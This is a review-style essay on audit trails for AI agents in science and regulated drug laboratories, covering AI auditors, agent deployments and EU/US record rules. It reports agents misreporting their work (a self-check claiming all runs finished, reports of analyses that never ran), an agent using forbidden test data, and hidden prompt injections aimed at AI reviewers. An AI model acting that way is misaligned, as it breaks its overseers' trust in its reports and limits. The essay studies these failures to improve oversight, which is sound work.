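A language model that audits a paper written by a similar model may miss the same faults that the writer missed. Evidence from self-checking offers some support for this worry. Lee and colleagues inspected the traces of 64 submissions by hand and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In one, Claude-Fable-5 planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of the program that launched the runs, and then wrote a second program to check that every run had finished. That program used the launcher's list, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete. A different model using the same list would have made the same mistake, but a simple script comparing the results with the original plan would have found the gap. Where the auditor gets its information can therefore matter as much as which model is used.

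An auditing model may also favour its own work. GPT-6-Astra judged all 135 papers, including 15 of its own, and gave its own the best results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, from the rival developer Anthropic, grade 30 of the papers again under the same criteria. It passed twice as many of them as GPT-6-Astra had, but ranked the developers in the same order, with OpenAI's agents ahead of Anthropic's. This makes favouritism a less likely explanation for the ranking, although 30 papers are a small sample. The difference in leniency is more worrying, because it means that a pass depends partly on which model does the audit. A laboratory that reports that an AI audit found no problems should name the auditing model, its instructions and the records it could open.

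Human labels are a better test than agreement between two models, because both models could miss the same fault. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as their annotators, it recognised more of the properly supported numbers than the fixed-rule checker did, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. They recommend using the model and the checker together. For their audit at Brookhaven, Luthra and colleagues compared labels from one developer's model with labels from another developer's model and from people.

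In the DiscoveryAgent test, Claude models had inserted the false claims, so the researchers chose GPT-5.6, from a different developer, as the auditor. They did not report results for a Claude auditor, so the test does not show how much changing developers helped.

An auditor can also be misled by what it reads. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites the BadScientist experiment, in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers in some configurations. Luo and colleagues note that people have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, and the retrieved documents in a trace could carry prompt injections too. A misled auditor with read-only access cannot change the log, but it can still reach the wrong verdict.

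### Finding the step that caused a failure

A reviewer who knows that a run failed may still not know which agent was at fault, or at which step. Luthra and colleagues say that identifying the agent and step automatically is still difficult, citing a 2025 study of multi-agent systems by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues. Two tools from 2026, StepFinder and AgentDebugX, attempt it.

Errors are hard to locate partly because the first visible sign of trouble may come long after its cause. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents take a research idea to a finished paper, three of which failed. In one of them, the coding agent made an error while building the standard method it was supposed to compare against. It replaced the method with simpler and simpler versions, without tracing the error to its source, until the experiment no longer tested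 the original idea. An investigator could blame the first error, the first simplification or the later decision to carry on, and would mark a system wrong if it named only a different step.

A more practical definition is the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. With software, an investigator can test this directly. During the protein task, DiscoveryAgent downloaded held-out test data despite instructions not to. An audit agent traced the later use of those data to the download and identified the round in which it occurred. The researchers restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the source and ran the work again from round 6. A further audit found no access to the test data in the later rounds. This is a single case, but the rerun let the researchers check the diagnosis in a way that reading the trace alone would not have.

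### From computation to the bench

None of the reviewers in these experiments had to judge a physical measurement. DiscoveryAgent cannot run laboratory equipment, and Lee and colleagues chose problems that agents could solve in code. The experiments' results should apply fairly well to faults that arise after the data are collected. An agent that ranks the twelve mixtures could leave out a bad injection, attach a number to the wrong well or skip a planned repeat, and a reviewer could find each of these faults by comparing the report with the log.

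These results apply much less well to faults at the bench. In computational work the files are the experiment, so a complete set can reveal almost anything that happened. In a chemistry laboratory, the log may record A7's mixture in well A7 when the technician has put A4's there. The report and the trace would agree but both be wrong, so an auditor that scored 0.965 on falsified claims could miss every swapped vial.

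Rerunning the work is also harder. Luthra and colleagues point out that a measurement can change or destroy the sample, so an experimenter may not be able to return to an earlier state and try a different step. An investigator who suspects an error at the seventh injection can restore the agent's software to that point, but can't recover the mixture the injection used up.

The twelve-sample run would produce about 200 tool calls, which a person could read in an afternoon, so an AI auditor may add less there than it did with thousands of steps of programming. A laboratory could run its own test by swapping two vials, changing an injection volume and altering a number in the report. One group of reviewers would get only the report, a second would also get the trace, and a third would get both, along with the raw instrument files and a retained portion of each sample. The altered number should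 be easy to find with the trace, and so should the changed volume if the instrument reported it correctly. Only the third group could check for the swapped vials by measuring the samples again.

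## Audit trails from working laboratories

None of the physical laboratories described below has compared reviewers in this way. Their records are still useful because they come from work with shared instruments, hand-prepared samples and changes of plan. Two deployments reported in November 2026, one in Toronto and one at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, provide the most detail.

### The Toronto campaign

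Liu and colleagues used their agent to look for the best way to turn p-toluidine, a simple aromatic compound, into an azo dye. The agent proposed a 28-well experiment with six oxidant systems at four doses each, plus four controls, and chemists reviewed it. People mixed the reactions by hand. The agent then chose the order of the measurements, interpreted them and ranked the oxidants. Potassium permanganate gave by far the most product, and the same well came first when the researchers measured the same peaks in the vendor's software.

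Two databases held the trace. PostgreSQL stored the scientific records, and MongoDB stored the agent's conversations, tool calls and plans. The agent could not alter its own tool-call history. However, a user who cleared the chat would also reset the agent's reasoning log, so the stated reasons for its actions might be lost even though the databases would still record the actions.

The agent also used the databases to run the campaign. At the start of each turn, it read the saved state instead of relying on the earlier conversation, so it could resume after a restart. An error in the records could therefore have changed what the agent did next.

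The longest stretch without a message from a researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. The logs are the main evidence of what happened in those hours, but they don't establish that the agent was unsupervised, since a researcher could have followed the campaign on the project room's display without typing anything.

The campaign's count also omits 12 of the instrument's 32 injections, which fell outside the campaign and did not count towards its limit. Eleven were single injections made before the approval, and one was a solvent blank. Anyone working out how much of a sample was left would also need the records of these injections.

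### Refused requests

Of the 465 tool calls in the main project room, software refused or deferred 12.

| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran | What it prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent execution was off | 1 | Agent process | An injection before the researcher allowed any |
| Campaign already existed | 2 | Agent process | A second set of limits for the same experiment |
| Repeated identical call | 3 | Agent process | A runaway loop of resubmissions |
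| Well already in the queue | 3 | Agent process | Spending two injections on one well |
| Another session held the instrument | 2 | Device service | Two submissions competing for the instrument |
| Instrument queue full | 1 | Device service | More than 20 runs in the queue |

Each refusal returned an error message with the reason, and the agent changed its approach. For example, when it tried to inject a well before the researcher had turned on agent execution and was refused, it posted the request in the project room.

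Only that one refusal concerned missing permission, and most of the others were housekeeping. The agent never asked for a forbidden well, an unapproved method or an injection over the limit, so the campaign did not test the most important checks. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes, so there were none during most of the long stretch without a researcher's message, perhaps because the agent had less to get wrong once the campaign was running.

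Liu and colleagues' count omits a thirteenth refusal, which happened after they exported the trace. Two wells, B2 and C4, had ended the campaign without usable data, and the researcher asked the agent to rerun both. The agent resubmitted B2, but the device service refused because someone was operating the instrument directly in the vendor's software. An exported trace should include the time at which it stops, or a reader may mistake the end of the file for the end of the work.

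### How the injection limit rose from 20 to 30

The researcher asked for the higher limit and a measurement of every well about 20 minutes after approving the campaign. The interface could not amend an approval, so the new limit was entered directly in the campaign record. The researcher was entitled to choose the limit, but someone with access to the record and no such authority could have made the same edit, with the same effect.

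The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough, but the edit may still have influenced the agent. Liu and colleagues later ran the agent on a simulated instrument that returned the saved data for whichever well it chose. With tighter limits, the agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. With a limit of 28, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at its 21st. Only one simulated campaign had that limit, so this finding is tentative. If it holds up, an investigator will need to know which limit was in force at the time to explain why the agent measured wells in a certain order.

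The campaign is a good argument for the single event log that Liu and colleagues list as future work, because in three cases the trace contains an effect but not its cause. The approval and the campaign record had different limits, and nothing in the approval workflow explained why. The agent flagged B2 and C4 as possible failed transfers, but people had filtered the samples by hand before the trace began, so nobody can use the trace to find out what went wrong. A session in the vendor's software caused the last refusal, and the agent's trace did not cover that session either.

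### The Brookhaven sessions

Luthra and colleagues recorded a team of agents working at an X-ray instrument of the National Synchrotron Light Source II. One scientist directed the team over three sessions, totalling more than 50 active hours, to map thin films of nanoparticles and find out how the particles had packed together. A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and passed work to four others, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement position and produced live plots and reports.

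The software kept all 4,794 messages between the scientist and the agents and among the agents. The scientist wrote about 17% of the messages but less than 1% of the text.

Few people would read a transcript that long to find out who had made a particular decision. After the experiments, an audit agent turned it into a linked record in five steps, using Claude Opus 5.5 for the judgements:

1. **Label the messages.** Two model raters, which could not see who had sent a message, labelled its main purpose as an idea, decision, finding, correction, question, status report or something else. A third rater settled disagreements.
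2. **Extract the events.** Two separate passes listed the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections in each relevant message. The pipeline kept an event that both passes found. If only one pass found it, two of three further checks had to confirm it. A repeated idea counted once, where it first appeared.
3. **Link the events.** The pipeline linked each decision to the idea it took up or the evidence it relied on. It linked each correction to the wrong claim, to the message that first caught the problem and to the message that reported the fix. Each link needed the support of two of three verifiers.
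4. **Find out how each matter ended.** The pipeline searched forward from every idea and correction for the message that settled it, and backward from every decision for the ideas it settled. It then searched forward again for reversals.
5. **Connect decisions to code and results.** The transcripts included each edit that an agent made with its editing tools, with the old text, the new text, the time and the author. The pipeline used these to build chains from an idea to a decision, an edit and a result.

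One chain records how the lead agent confirmed the setting for the misplaced 0.05 mm grid, the scientist noticed the error on the plot, and another agent then fixed the code.

In the second session, the scientist noticed that one measurement seemed to have an extra peak. The lead agent agreed and asked the analysis agent to compare that measurement with its neighbours. The analysis agent's first script missed the peak. The agent then estimated the peak's position from the plotted curves and wrote a second script that located it precisely. The team used that peak to guide later measurements. Someone reading only the second script would not know that the scientist's observation had started the search.

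### Who found and fixed the errors

The pipeline found 392 corrections. In each session, between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved more than one participant in making, catching or fixing the error.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Two or more participants | 61% | 68% | 59% |
| Two or more agents | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| One participant made, caught and fixed the error | 13% | 7% | 9% |
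| Scientist caught the error | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| No message in which the error began | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Fix needed, but no message reported one | 0% | 5% | 3% |

These figures describe how one team worked, with no single agent for comparison, so they don't show that several participants catch more errors than one would. The team's structure also makes shared corrections likely, since the lead agent passes most of the work to others and reports on it afterwards.

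The last two rows show the limits of even a full transcript. In 36 cases the pipeline found no message that introduced the error, and in 12 cases, counted separately, it found no report of a needed fix. In those 12, the error may have been fixed without anyone mentioning it, or it may have remained. The transcript can't show which, but a later version of the code might.

The record also contains the scientist's mistakes, including the wrong data folder, a value off by a factor of ten, and a statement that the team had collected no data when the files were already on disk. Agents caught these three. The scientist was often the one to notice results that made no physical sense, such as orientations fitted to patterns without valid peaks.

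The second session also shows why the trail should not depend on an agent's memory. The lead agent could take in less text at once than in the other sessions, and its software condensed the conversation 21 times to make room, compared with once or twice in each of the others. Other agents corrected many of its statements about their programs. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the frequent condensing and the corrections may be connected. An agent could misremember a permission in the same way, so *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) advises that an agent's remembered approval must never replace the authorization record. The advice draws on deployments at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois.

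### Do people and other models agree with the audit?

The agents at Brookhaven ran on a Claude model, and so did the audit pipeline. To see whether the results depended on this, Luthra and colleagues had two people and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Astra, label samples of the same material. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

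```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people assigned the same purpose to 57% of the 60 sampled messages. Agreement by chance would have been about 19%, so kappa was (0.57 − 0.19) ÷ (1 − 0.19), or 0.47.

| Judgement | Between the two people | People and pipeline | GPT models and pipeline |
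|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose of a message | 0.47 | 0.44 and 0.48 | 0.68 and 0.71 |
| Whether a message contains interpretation or only passes something on | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.16 to 0.36 | 0.53 to 0.88 |
| Whether an event concerns operations, or method and science | One person only | 0.65 | 0.91 for both |

The pipeline agreed with each person on the purpose of a message about as well as the people agreed with each other. The sample was deliberately difficult, with 17 messages on which the pipeline's own raters had disagreed. The second judgement was less reliable. The models counted any interpretation in a message, as instructed, while the people tended to go by what most of the message was about.

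The models consistently agreed more with one another than with the human raters. This could mean they applied the written definitions more consistently, or that language models interpret text in similar ways that differ from how people do. Agreement between the pipeline's own two raters was at least 0.86, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because both were the same model with differently worded instructions.

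Whole chains are a harder test because one wrong link makes the chain fail. The human annotator accepted 18 of 21 correction chains and 8 of 13 decision chains. The two GPT models accepted 84% and 79% of all 392 correction chains, and 87% and 84% of 450 decision chains. Each GPT model accepted 12 of the 13 decision chains that the annotator judged. With so few chains, the difference could be due to chance, but the models may be more lenient than a person.

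The main result hardly changed when Luthra and colleagues kept only the chains that both GPT models accepted. The share of corrections with several participants went from 59–68% to 58–70%, and the share of decisions that drew on someone else's idea or evidence fell from 42–52% to 37–46%. An investigator could therefore rely on the overall pattern, but should read the original messages before blaming anyone for a particular error. The human raters may not have been independent of the study, since the paper gives only their initials, which match those of two of its authors.

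### What nobody could recover from old microscope files

Luthra and colleagues had transcripts because they had planned to keep them, but most laboratories have only the files their instruments happened to save. In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) tried to work out from such files how people had used one atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip. Their archive contained 118,298 records from 2023 to 2026.

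The researchers divided the records into 1,223 sessions, treating any gap of an hour as a break. They could tell when an operator zoomed in, moved to a new spot or took the same image again with different settings. In sessions that people seemed to have run by hand, such retries made up 19% of the measurements and took 32% of the measuring time. Operators presumably retried an image because they judged the first one inadequate. The files record thousands of these retries but never what was wrong with the image.

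| Question | What the files offered | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| What was the sample? | Folder names that identified the material for about 20% of records | The material for the other 80% |
| When did someone change the tip? | 359 sudden changes in calibration | Which of them were new tips; a nearly identical new tip would leave no sign |
| Who or what was in control? | The rhythm of the measurements, which is more regular under a program | The person, script or agent |
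| What did the operator try? | Differences between saved images | Unsaved adjustments and failed operations |
| Why did the operator do it? | Nothing | The reasons |

Some of the recovered facts depend on the researchers' choices. They counted a possible tip change when the calibration moved by 25%, which splits the archive into 360 stretches. A threshold of 15% splits it into 489. Other findings are ambiguous because the sample names are missing. The laboratory studied one material for weeks or months before moving to the next, so a setting that seems to drift over a year may only reflect a change of sample.

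About half of the measuring time fell outside 8:00 to 18:00. This suggests a lot of unattended work, but Kalinin and colleagues could not tell from the files who or what was running the microscope at night. An incident investigator would need to find that out early.

They recommend that future instruments record who or what controlled every action, and that the records include failures and rejected actions. For an AI-controlled experiment, the records would also include the goal, the evidence, the options considered, the choice and any human override. People would need to explain only consequential choices, such as why they stopped an experiment, and not each turn of a knob.

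*Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment by a team that included several of the same researchers. The team gave an agent one broad question about a ceramic, and the software maintained a shared record of the task, measurements, earlier decisions, known limitations and remaining budget while the agent worked through 13 locations. This shows that decisions can be recorded as they are made, at least when software makes them.

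The audit trail needs the agent's code as well as its reasons, because the reasons alone would not be enough to repeat the experiment. When Slautin and colleagues ran the image analysis several times, the agent kept returning to the same ideas, such as distance from a boundary between domains, but often wrote different code to calculate them. "Measure near a boundary" could therefore lead to different points in different runs.

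### Commands, reports and physical effects

A log of commands would have been badly misleading in an experiment at Boston College. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) let an agent prepare the tip of a microscope that images individual atoms, as described in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*. In one run, the motor that moves the tip over long distances had jammed. The agent commanded 6,000 steps, but later analysis of the images showed that the tip had moved only about 6.5 nanometres. In another run, the agent could not find a clean area, so a person turned the sample holder by 120 degrees. No tool call could represent this adjustment because the software had no control over it.

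Cheng and colleagues had designed their software to take related measurements after every change and log them. The operator already knew about the jam, but the before-and-after images confirmed it and showed how little the tip had moved. Logging these measurements is a good precaution, though the designer has to choose in advance which ones to link to each command, and a fault may affect something they don't cover.

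The opposite problem is a report of a command that never ran. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes models at the Advanced Photon Source that wrote complete reports comparing two calibrations, with a table of results and file sizes, although the analysis had never run. One cause was a gateway between the model and its tools that could drop a tool call without reporting it. A transcript would contain a convincing report and no error. Software now checks whether a tool has run before passing on a result, and reports that nothing ran if repeated attempts fail.

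An auditor can make the same check later if the conversation and the data share an identifier. *Lightfall* (2026), a control platform for synchrotron instruments, saves the agent's tool calls to the laboratory's logbook with the identifier of the run they started. An auditor would therefore have reason to suspect a result with no run identifier.

### Feasibility and safety

The Toronto and Brookhaven deployments show that a laboratory can keep a detailed trace while agents operate a real instrument for hours. Ordinary databases and saved transcripts were enough. The traces also provided practical information, such as which requests the software had refused and how long a change took to reach the instrument. At Brookhaven, the first measurement using a new objective or search region typically came 22 minutes after the scientist asked for the change.

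It is less clear that an outsider could have used these traces, because the people who analysed each system's records had also designed the system and already knew what had happened. Luthra and colleagues have published their definitions and a cleaned excerpt of one session's audit, but the full data are available only on request and subject to the facility's security policy.

Neither deployment can show that such systems are safe, or that the trail made them safer. The Toronto deployment covered one instrument, one plate and one campaign. If a flaw in its checks let through one bad injection in every hundred, at random, a campaign of 20 injections would still finish without a bad one about 82% of the time (0.99^20). The researchers also never used the emergency stop during the campaign, so they don't know how it would perform in real use.

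Brookhaven had more hours but only one scientist, one instrument and one brand of agent. The agent that operated the instrument was so cautious that it asked before slightly changing a sample's name. A different model might not ask, and a less experienced scientist might not notice points on the wrong grid. The audit also took place after the experiments, so it could not have prevented problems during them.

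Tripathi and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios meant to provoke dangerous motor commands and ran them with four models. In 15 of 200 trials, the system produced an unsafe command when its only protection was written instructions to the model, but it produced none when software checked each command before sending it. The motors were simulated, so the test could include only the faults, such as jams, that someone had thought to program.

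## What inspections of regulated laboratories have shown

The people who read the traces in Toronto and at Brookhaven had also built the systems. Government inspectors read the audit trails in drug manufacturing, and have done so under a US rule on electronic records since 1997. Their findings are the longest record of what happens to audit trails when staff have a motive to get around them, though nearly all the findings concern people working without AI.

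### The US rule and ALCOA+

The rule is 21 CFR Part 11, the US federal regulation on electronic records and signatures. Paragraph 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped trail of every operator entry or action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier value. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record and let FDA inspect and copy it. Many laboratories also record the reasons for changes, which the paragraph does not mention. Pharmaguideline's *Audit Trail Requirements in Pharmaceuticals* (2014), a trade summary, lists them along with the old and new values and failed login attempts.

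Companies complained that Part 11 was expensive and discouraged new technology. In 2003 FDA announced that, while it reconsidered the rule, it would not normally take action over Part 11's own requirements for audit trails, validation, record retention and copying. It continued to enforce Part 11's limits on who may use a system, as well as other drug regulations, known as predicate rules, that required complete laboratory data. A company could use a documented risk assessment to decide how much of an audit trail it needed, but it was still in breach if it could not produce the data behind a result.

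Inspectors often describe good records with the acronym ALCOA+. The first five qualities in the table make up the original ALCOA, and the plus sign stands for the other four.

| Quality | What it means for the injection of well A7 |
|---|---|
| Attributable | The entry names the chemist who approved the injection and the agent that requested it |
| Legible | A reader can make sense of the entry |
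| Contemporaneous | The software writes the entry at 10:10, when it sends the command |
| Original | The laboratory keeps the instrument's data file as well as any summary |
| Accurate | The recorded volume is the volume injected |
| Complete | Failed and repeated injections stay in the log |
| Consistent | Events are in order, and the clocks agree |
| Enduring | The entry remains readable for the whole retention period |
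| Available | An inspector can find the entry and obtain a copy |

An agent makes the requirement for "original" records harder to meet, because a busy reader may treat its fluent summaries as the data. An inspector would want to see the data files behind an agent's claim such as "A7 worked best."

### Falsified results and deleted records

Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, recalled all its products in 2005. FDA inspectors reported that staff had replaced failing test results with passing ones. Their methods included swapping vials, pasting in parts of other chromatograms and changing the recorded weights of samples.

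Changing a recorded sample weight can turn a failing result into a passing one because the result is the amount of drug found divided by the sample weight. Suppose a sample weighs 100 mg, the instrument measures 92 mg of the drug in it, and the lower limit is 95%. The sample fails at 92%. If the analyst changes the recorded weight to 96 mg, the result becomes 92 ÷ 96, or about 96%, and the sample passes. The chromatogram is genuine and the arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer who sees only the final report would find nothing wrong. An audit trail that keeps the old weight would show the change.

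The inspectors also reported that Able's quality unit had not reviewed the audit trails in its data system. Four former employees pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2007.

According to the US Department of Justice, managers at Fresenius Kabi Oncology's plant in Kalyani, India, which made ingredients for cancer drugs, told staff to remove or delete records before an FDA inspection in 2013. Staff took away computers and paper documents and deleted spreadsheets. The company pleaded guilty in 2021 and agreed to pay $50 million in fines and forfeiture. An audit trail stored only on one of those computers would have been removed with it, which is a good reason to keep a copy, or at least an anchor, where the plant's managers can't reach it.

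Other practices, such as sharing logins, are common enough for FDA to discuss them in its 2018 guidance on data integrity. Some laboratories also inject a real sample under a name such as "test" or "prep", look at the result, and run the official test only if the sample seems likely to pass. FDA has cited laboratories for this in warning letters, the public letters it sends to companies over serious violations.

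The Toronto instrument also ran injections outside the agent's campaign, apparently for innocent reasons. But in a drug laboratory, an inspector would ask for the purpose and result of each injection, and a log that covered only the campaign would not contain them.

### Why the findings do not give a rate

Counting inspection findings will not show what share of laboratories tamper with their records, because inspectors go where they expect trouble. FDA's guide for inspections before a drug's approval, which the agency revised in 2026, now emphasises risk in deciding whether a visit is necessary, according to RAPS's *FDA revises compliance guide on pre-approval inspections*.

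Suppose 50 of 1,000 laboratories falsify results. Inspectors visit 100, chosen well enough to include 25 of those 50, and detect falsification in 15. The published figure would be 15%, three times the true rate of 5%, even though inspectors would have missed 35 of the 50.

The quality of the audit trail also affects the count. Inspectors can find deletions in a complete trail, but if a laboratory doesn't have one, they may be able to cite it only for the missing trail. Better logging could therefore make an industry look more dishonest. A rise in citations from one year to the next might mean more misconduct, or only that more inspectors had learned to open the electronic files instead of reading the printouts.

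Cases like Able's are still good evidence of how an audit trail can fail. They cannot show how often audit trails deter falsification, because an analyst who decides not to falsify data leaves no falsified record for an inspector to find.

### The draft revision of Annex 11

The European Union's rules for good manufacturing practice (GMP) have an annex on computerised systems. The version in force, the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), says only that companies should consider an audit trail after a risk assessment. The draft revision, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, is much stricter. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, prepared the draft with the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

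| Subject | 2011 version | Draft revision |
|---|---|---|
| When a system needs a trail | The company considers it, based on risk | Whenever the system controls processes or handles data, and users can change data, settings or access |
| Contents | Relevant changes and deletions, with a reason | All manual user interactions; for each change, the user, role, old and new values, date, time and reason |
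| Switching it off | Not mentioned in the audit-trail section | Only an administrator with no part in GMP work can do so, and this creates an entry |
| Review | Regularly | By someone not directly involved in the work, normally before the company releases the batch |

The third row deals with audit trails that someone has switched off. The trail records nothing while it is off, so an investigator may mistake the gap for a period without activity. Logging the switch-off at least shows when the gap began and who caused it. The draft treats changes to the system clock the same way, since anyone who can set the clock back can backdate an entry.

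In the draft, PIC/S accepts that reading every entry may not be effective, and recommends targeting changes to critical data, repeated work, omissions and unexplained departures from the process. Above all, reviewers should check whether the stated reason for a change is sound. For the twelve-sample run, a reviewer would start with the amendment that raised the limit for A7 to 5 µL. The stated reason was "expect a weak peak", but A7 gave the largest peak area of the twelve, and even after correcting for volume its signal was well above half that of A4. The reviewer would want to know why the chemist had expected a weak peak.

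Users must also be able to sort and search the audit trail, or export it to a tool that can. Flat, locked files are not acceptable, so a 300-page PDF of an AI agent's tool calls would not satisfy an inspector.

The draft requires every user to have a personal account and calls shared accounts a violation of data integrity unless they are read-only. People who do GMP work must not have administrator rights, which in a small research group would often rule out the person who built the agent. Where GMP requires a signature, the user must fully log in again to sign, so a chemist's click on an approval screen in a session opened an hour earlier would not count.

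Older software cannot always meet such demands. If a system has no field for the reason behind a change, ECA Academy's *Audit Trail* advises writing the reason on paper and reviewing it with the rest of the batch record. It also says that repairs made directly in a database must go through formal change control, no matter who makes them. In a drug plant, the direct database edit to the Toronto injection limit would have needed a documented request and approval beforehand.

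The draft fits agents poorly. It requires a log of manual user interactions, which, read literally, would include the chemist's typed request and her approval but not the 200 tool calls in between. Its glossary defines the audit trail more broadly, as something that should let a reader reconstruct how any electronic record was created, changed or deleted, and that clearly includes an agent's changes. The section on identity also gives no guidance on accounts that belong to software. If an agent writes data for two chemists through one service account, the account looks very much like a shared login, and a cautious company would treat it as one.

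### Annex 22 and the exclusion of generative models

A second draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, would be the EU's first GMP annex on AI. It covers models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The models must be static, so they cannot learn during use, and deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. A camera system that sorts good tablets from chipped ones could qualify. The draft says companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. Companies may use them in non-critical work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

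The draft also says that during testing, the system should record which features of the data led to each classification and, where applicable, the model's confidence level. If a person makes the final decision and the company has tested the model less thoroughly for that reason, the company must keep records of the human review and monitor the reviewer's performance as it would any other manual process. Depending on the risk, this could mean checking every output.

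Reviewers can check every output and still miss a fault. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that rated the seriousness of deviations, which are departures from a plant's procedures. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When reviewers later compared several months of ratings, they noticed that one site never received a high rating. The tool had learned from a plant that made sterile products, so it looked for words such as "sterile". It did not find them in the events from this site, which did packaging, and rated those events too low.

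An ordinary audit-trail review would probably have missed this too, because it is meant to catch suspicious changes and nobody had changed anything. The reviewers found the fault because the ratings were stored with the site's name. A laboratory that reviews an agent's work should therefore check single entries and also look for patterns across many runs, such as the agent always discarding outliers from one instrument.

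The case for excluding language models rests on testing. A company can test a fixed, deterministic model once and expect it to treat the same input the same way next year. The EOS agent varied its tool calls when given the same request, so a single successful test would have been weak evidence about the next run. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that language models also conflict with the draft's other requirements. A company that does not know what a model was trained on cannot show that its test data were absent from the training data. A model's explanation of its answer may be made up afterwards, and the probabilities it assigns to words do not measure whether the answer is true.

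Opponents of the exclusion argue that the rules should depend on what a company uses a model for. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026), an industry conference report, states that many respondents to the consultation asked regulators to consider how critical a use is and what controls surround it, rather than prohibit a technology outright. A language model that proposes an injection volume to software with a fixed limit poses less risk than one that decides whether to release a batch.

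Determinism is also an imperfect measure of reliability. The deviation tool was wrong about the packaging site month after month, and a consistent error like that can be worse than a random one because no single answer differs noticeably from the rest.

EMA took the objection seriously enough to hold a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), the event's announcement, lists questions including whether safeguards around a generative model can reliably catch fabricated data, whether they adequately address auditability, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for such models whatever the safeguards. The answers will affect how much manufacturers need to log. If regulators exclude language models outright, a manufacturer has little reason to keep detailed agent traces. If regulators allow them with safeguards, it will have to show that the safeguards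 worked in each run, and the trace is the obvious evidence.

Neither Annex 11 nor Annex 22 was final on 25 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad*. Until they are final, the 2011 version of Annex 11 applies. The public consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 and 1,300 on Annex 22. EMA's inspectors had planned to finish both in the last quarter of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 for Annex 22.

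### The Purolea letter

The US has no equivalent of Annex 22, and FDA has so far applied its existing rules. On 2 April 2026 it sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan (FDA, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). According to PharmTech (2026), the company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA objected that the company had not reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance before using them, and cited a long-standing regulation on the duties of the quality unit. The letter also faulted the company's process validation, which is meant to show that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended product. The law firm AGG concludes from the case in *Won't Get Fooled Again* that a company cannot rely on an AI agent to tell it which rules apply. Purolea has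 since stopped making drugs, according to ECA Academy's *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* (2026).

Some commentators call Purolea's warning letter the first AI warning letter, while NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth to mention AI. Both descriptions are defensible. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) explains that the earlier letters were about whether an AI product was itself a medical device. Purolea's appears to be the first about a manufacturer relying on AI in its own work.

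The letter is weak evidence about prompt logging. A perfect log of Purolea's prompts would not have corrected the documents or supplied the missing review. A record of approvals might have helped, because a specification without a reviewer's name is easy to spot, and software could have blocked its use.

### Which prompts become regulated records

None of these rules mentions prompts, so a company has to work out each prompt's status from what it does. Part 11 applies to electronic records that another FDA regulation requires. A prompt therefore matters if a required record, or a decision about a product, depends on it. The classifications below follow from that principle, but an inspector might disagree with some of them.

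| Use of AI in a drug laboratory | Is the prompt a regulated record? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chemist asks a chatbot how a chromatography method works | No | No required record depends on the answer |
| An agent drafts a new procedure | Probably not, but the approved procedure and evidence of its review are | A person checks the text and takes responsibility for it |
| A chemist tells an agent to reprocess a release test with different peak settings | Yes | The instruction changed a result that decides whether patients receive the batch |
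| An agent rates the seriousness of a deviation | Yes, if the rating affects what happens to the product | Nobody could reconstruct the decision without the input |
| A company writes standing instructions for an approved laboratory agent | Yes, as part of the system's configuration | Changing them can change every later result |

The last row is easy to overlook because standing instructions look like ordinary text. If a company has validated an agent with version 14 of its instructions, moving to version 15 changes a validated system, even if the only difference is one sentence about how to treat weak peaks. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) makes the related point that a company's quality-system records should include its evidence that an AI tool works as intended. If Annex 22 kept its present wording, a language model probably could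 not be used in Europe for the reprocessing in the third row.

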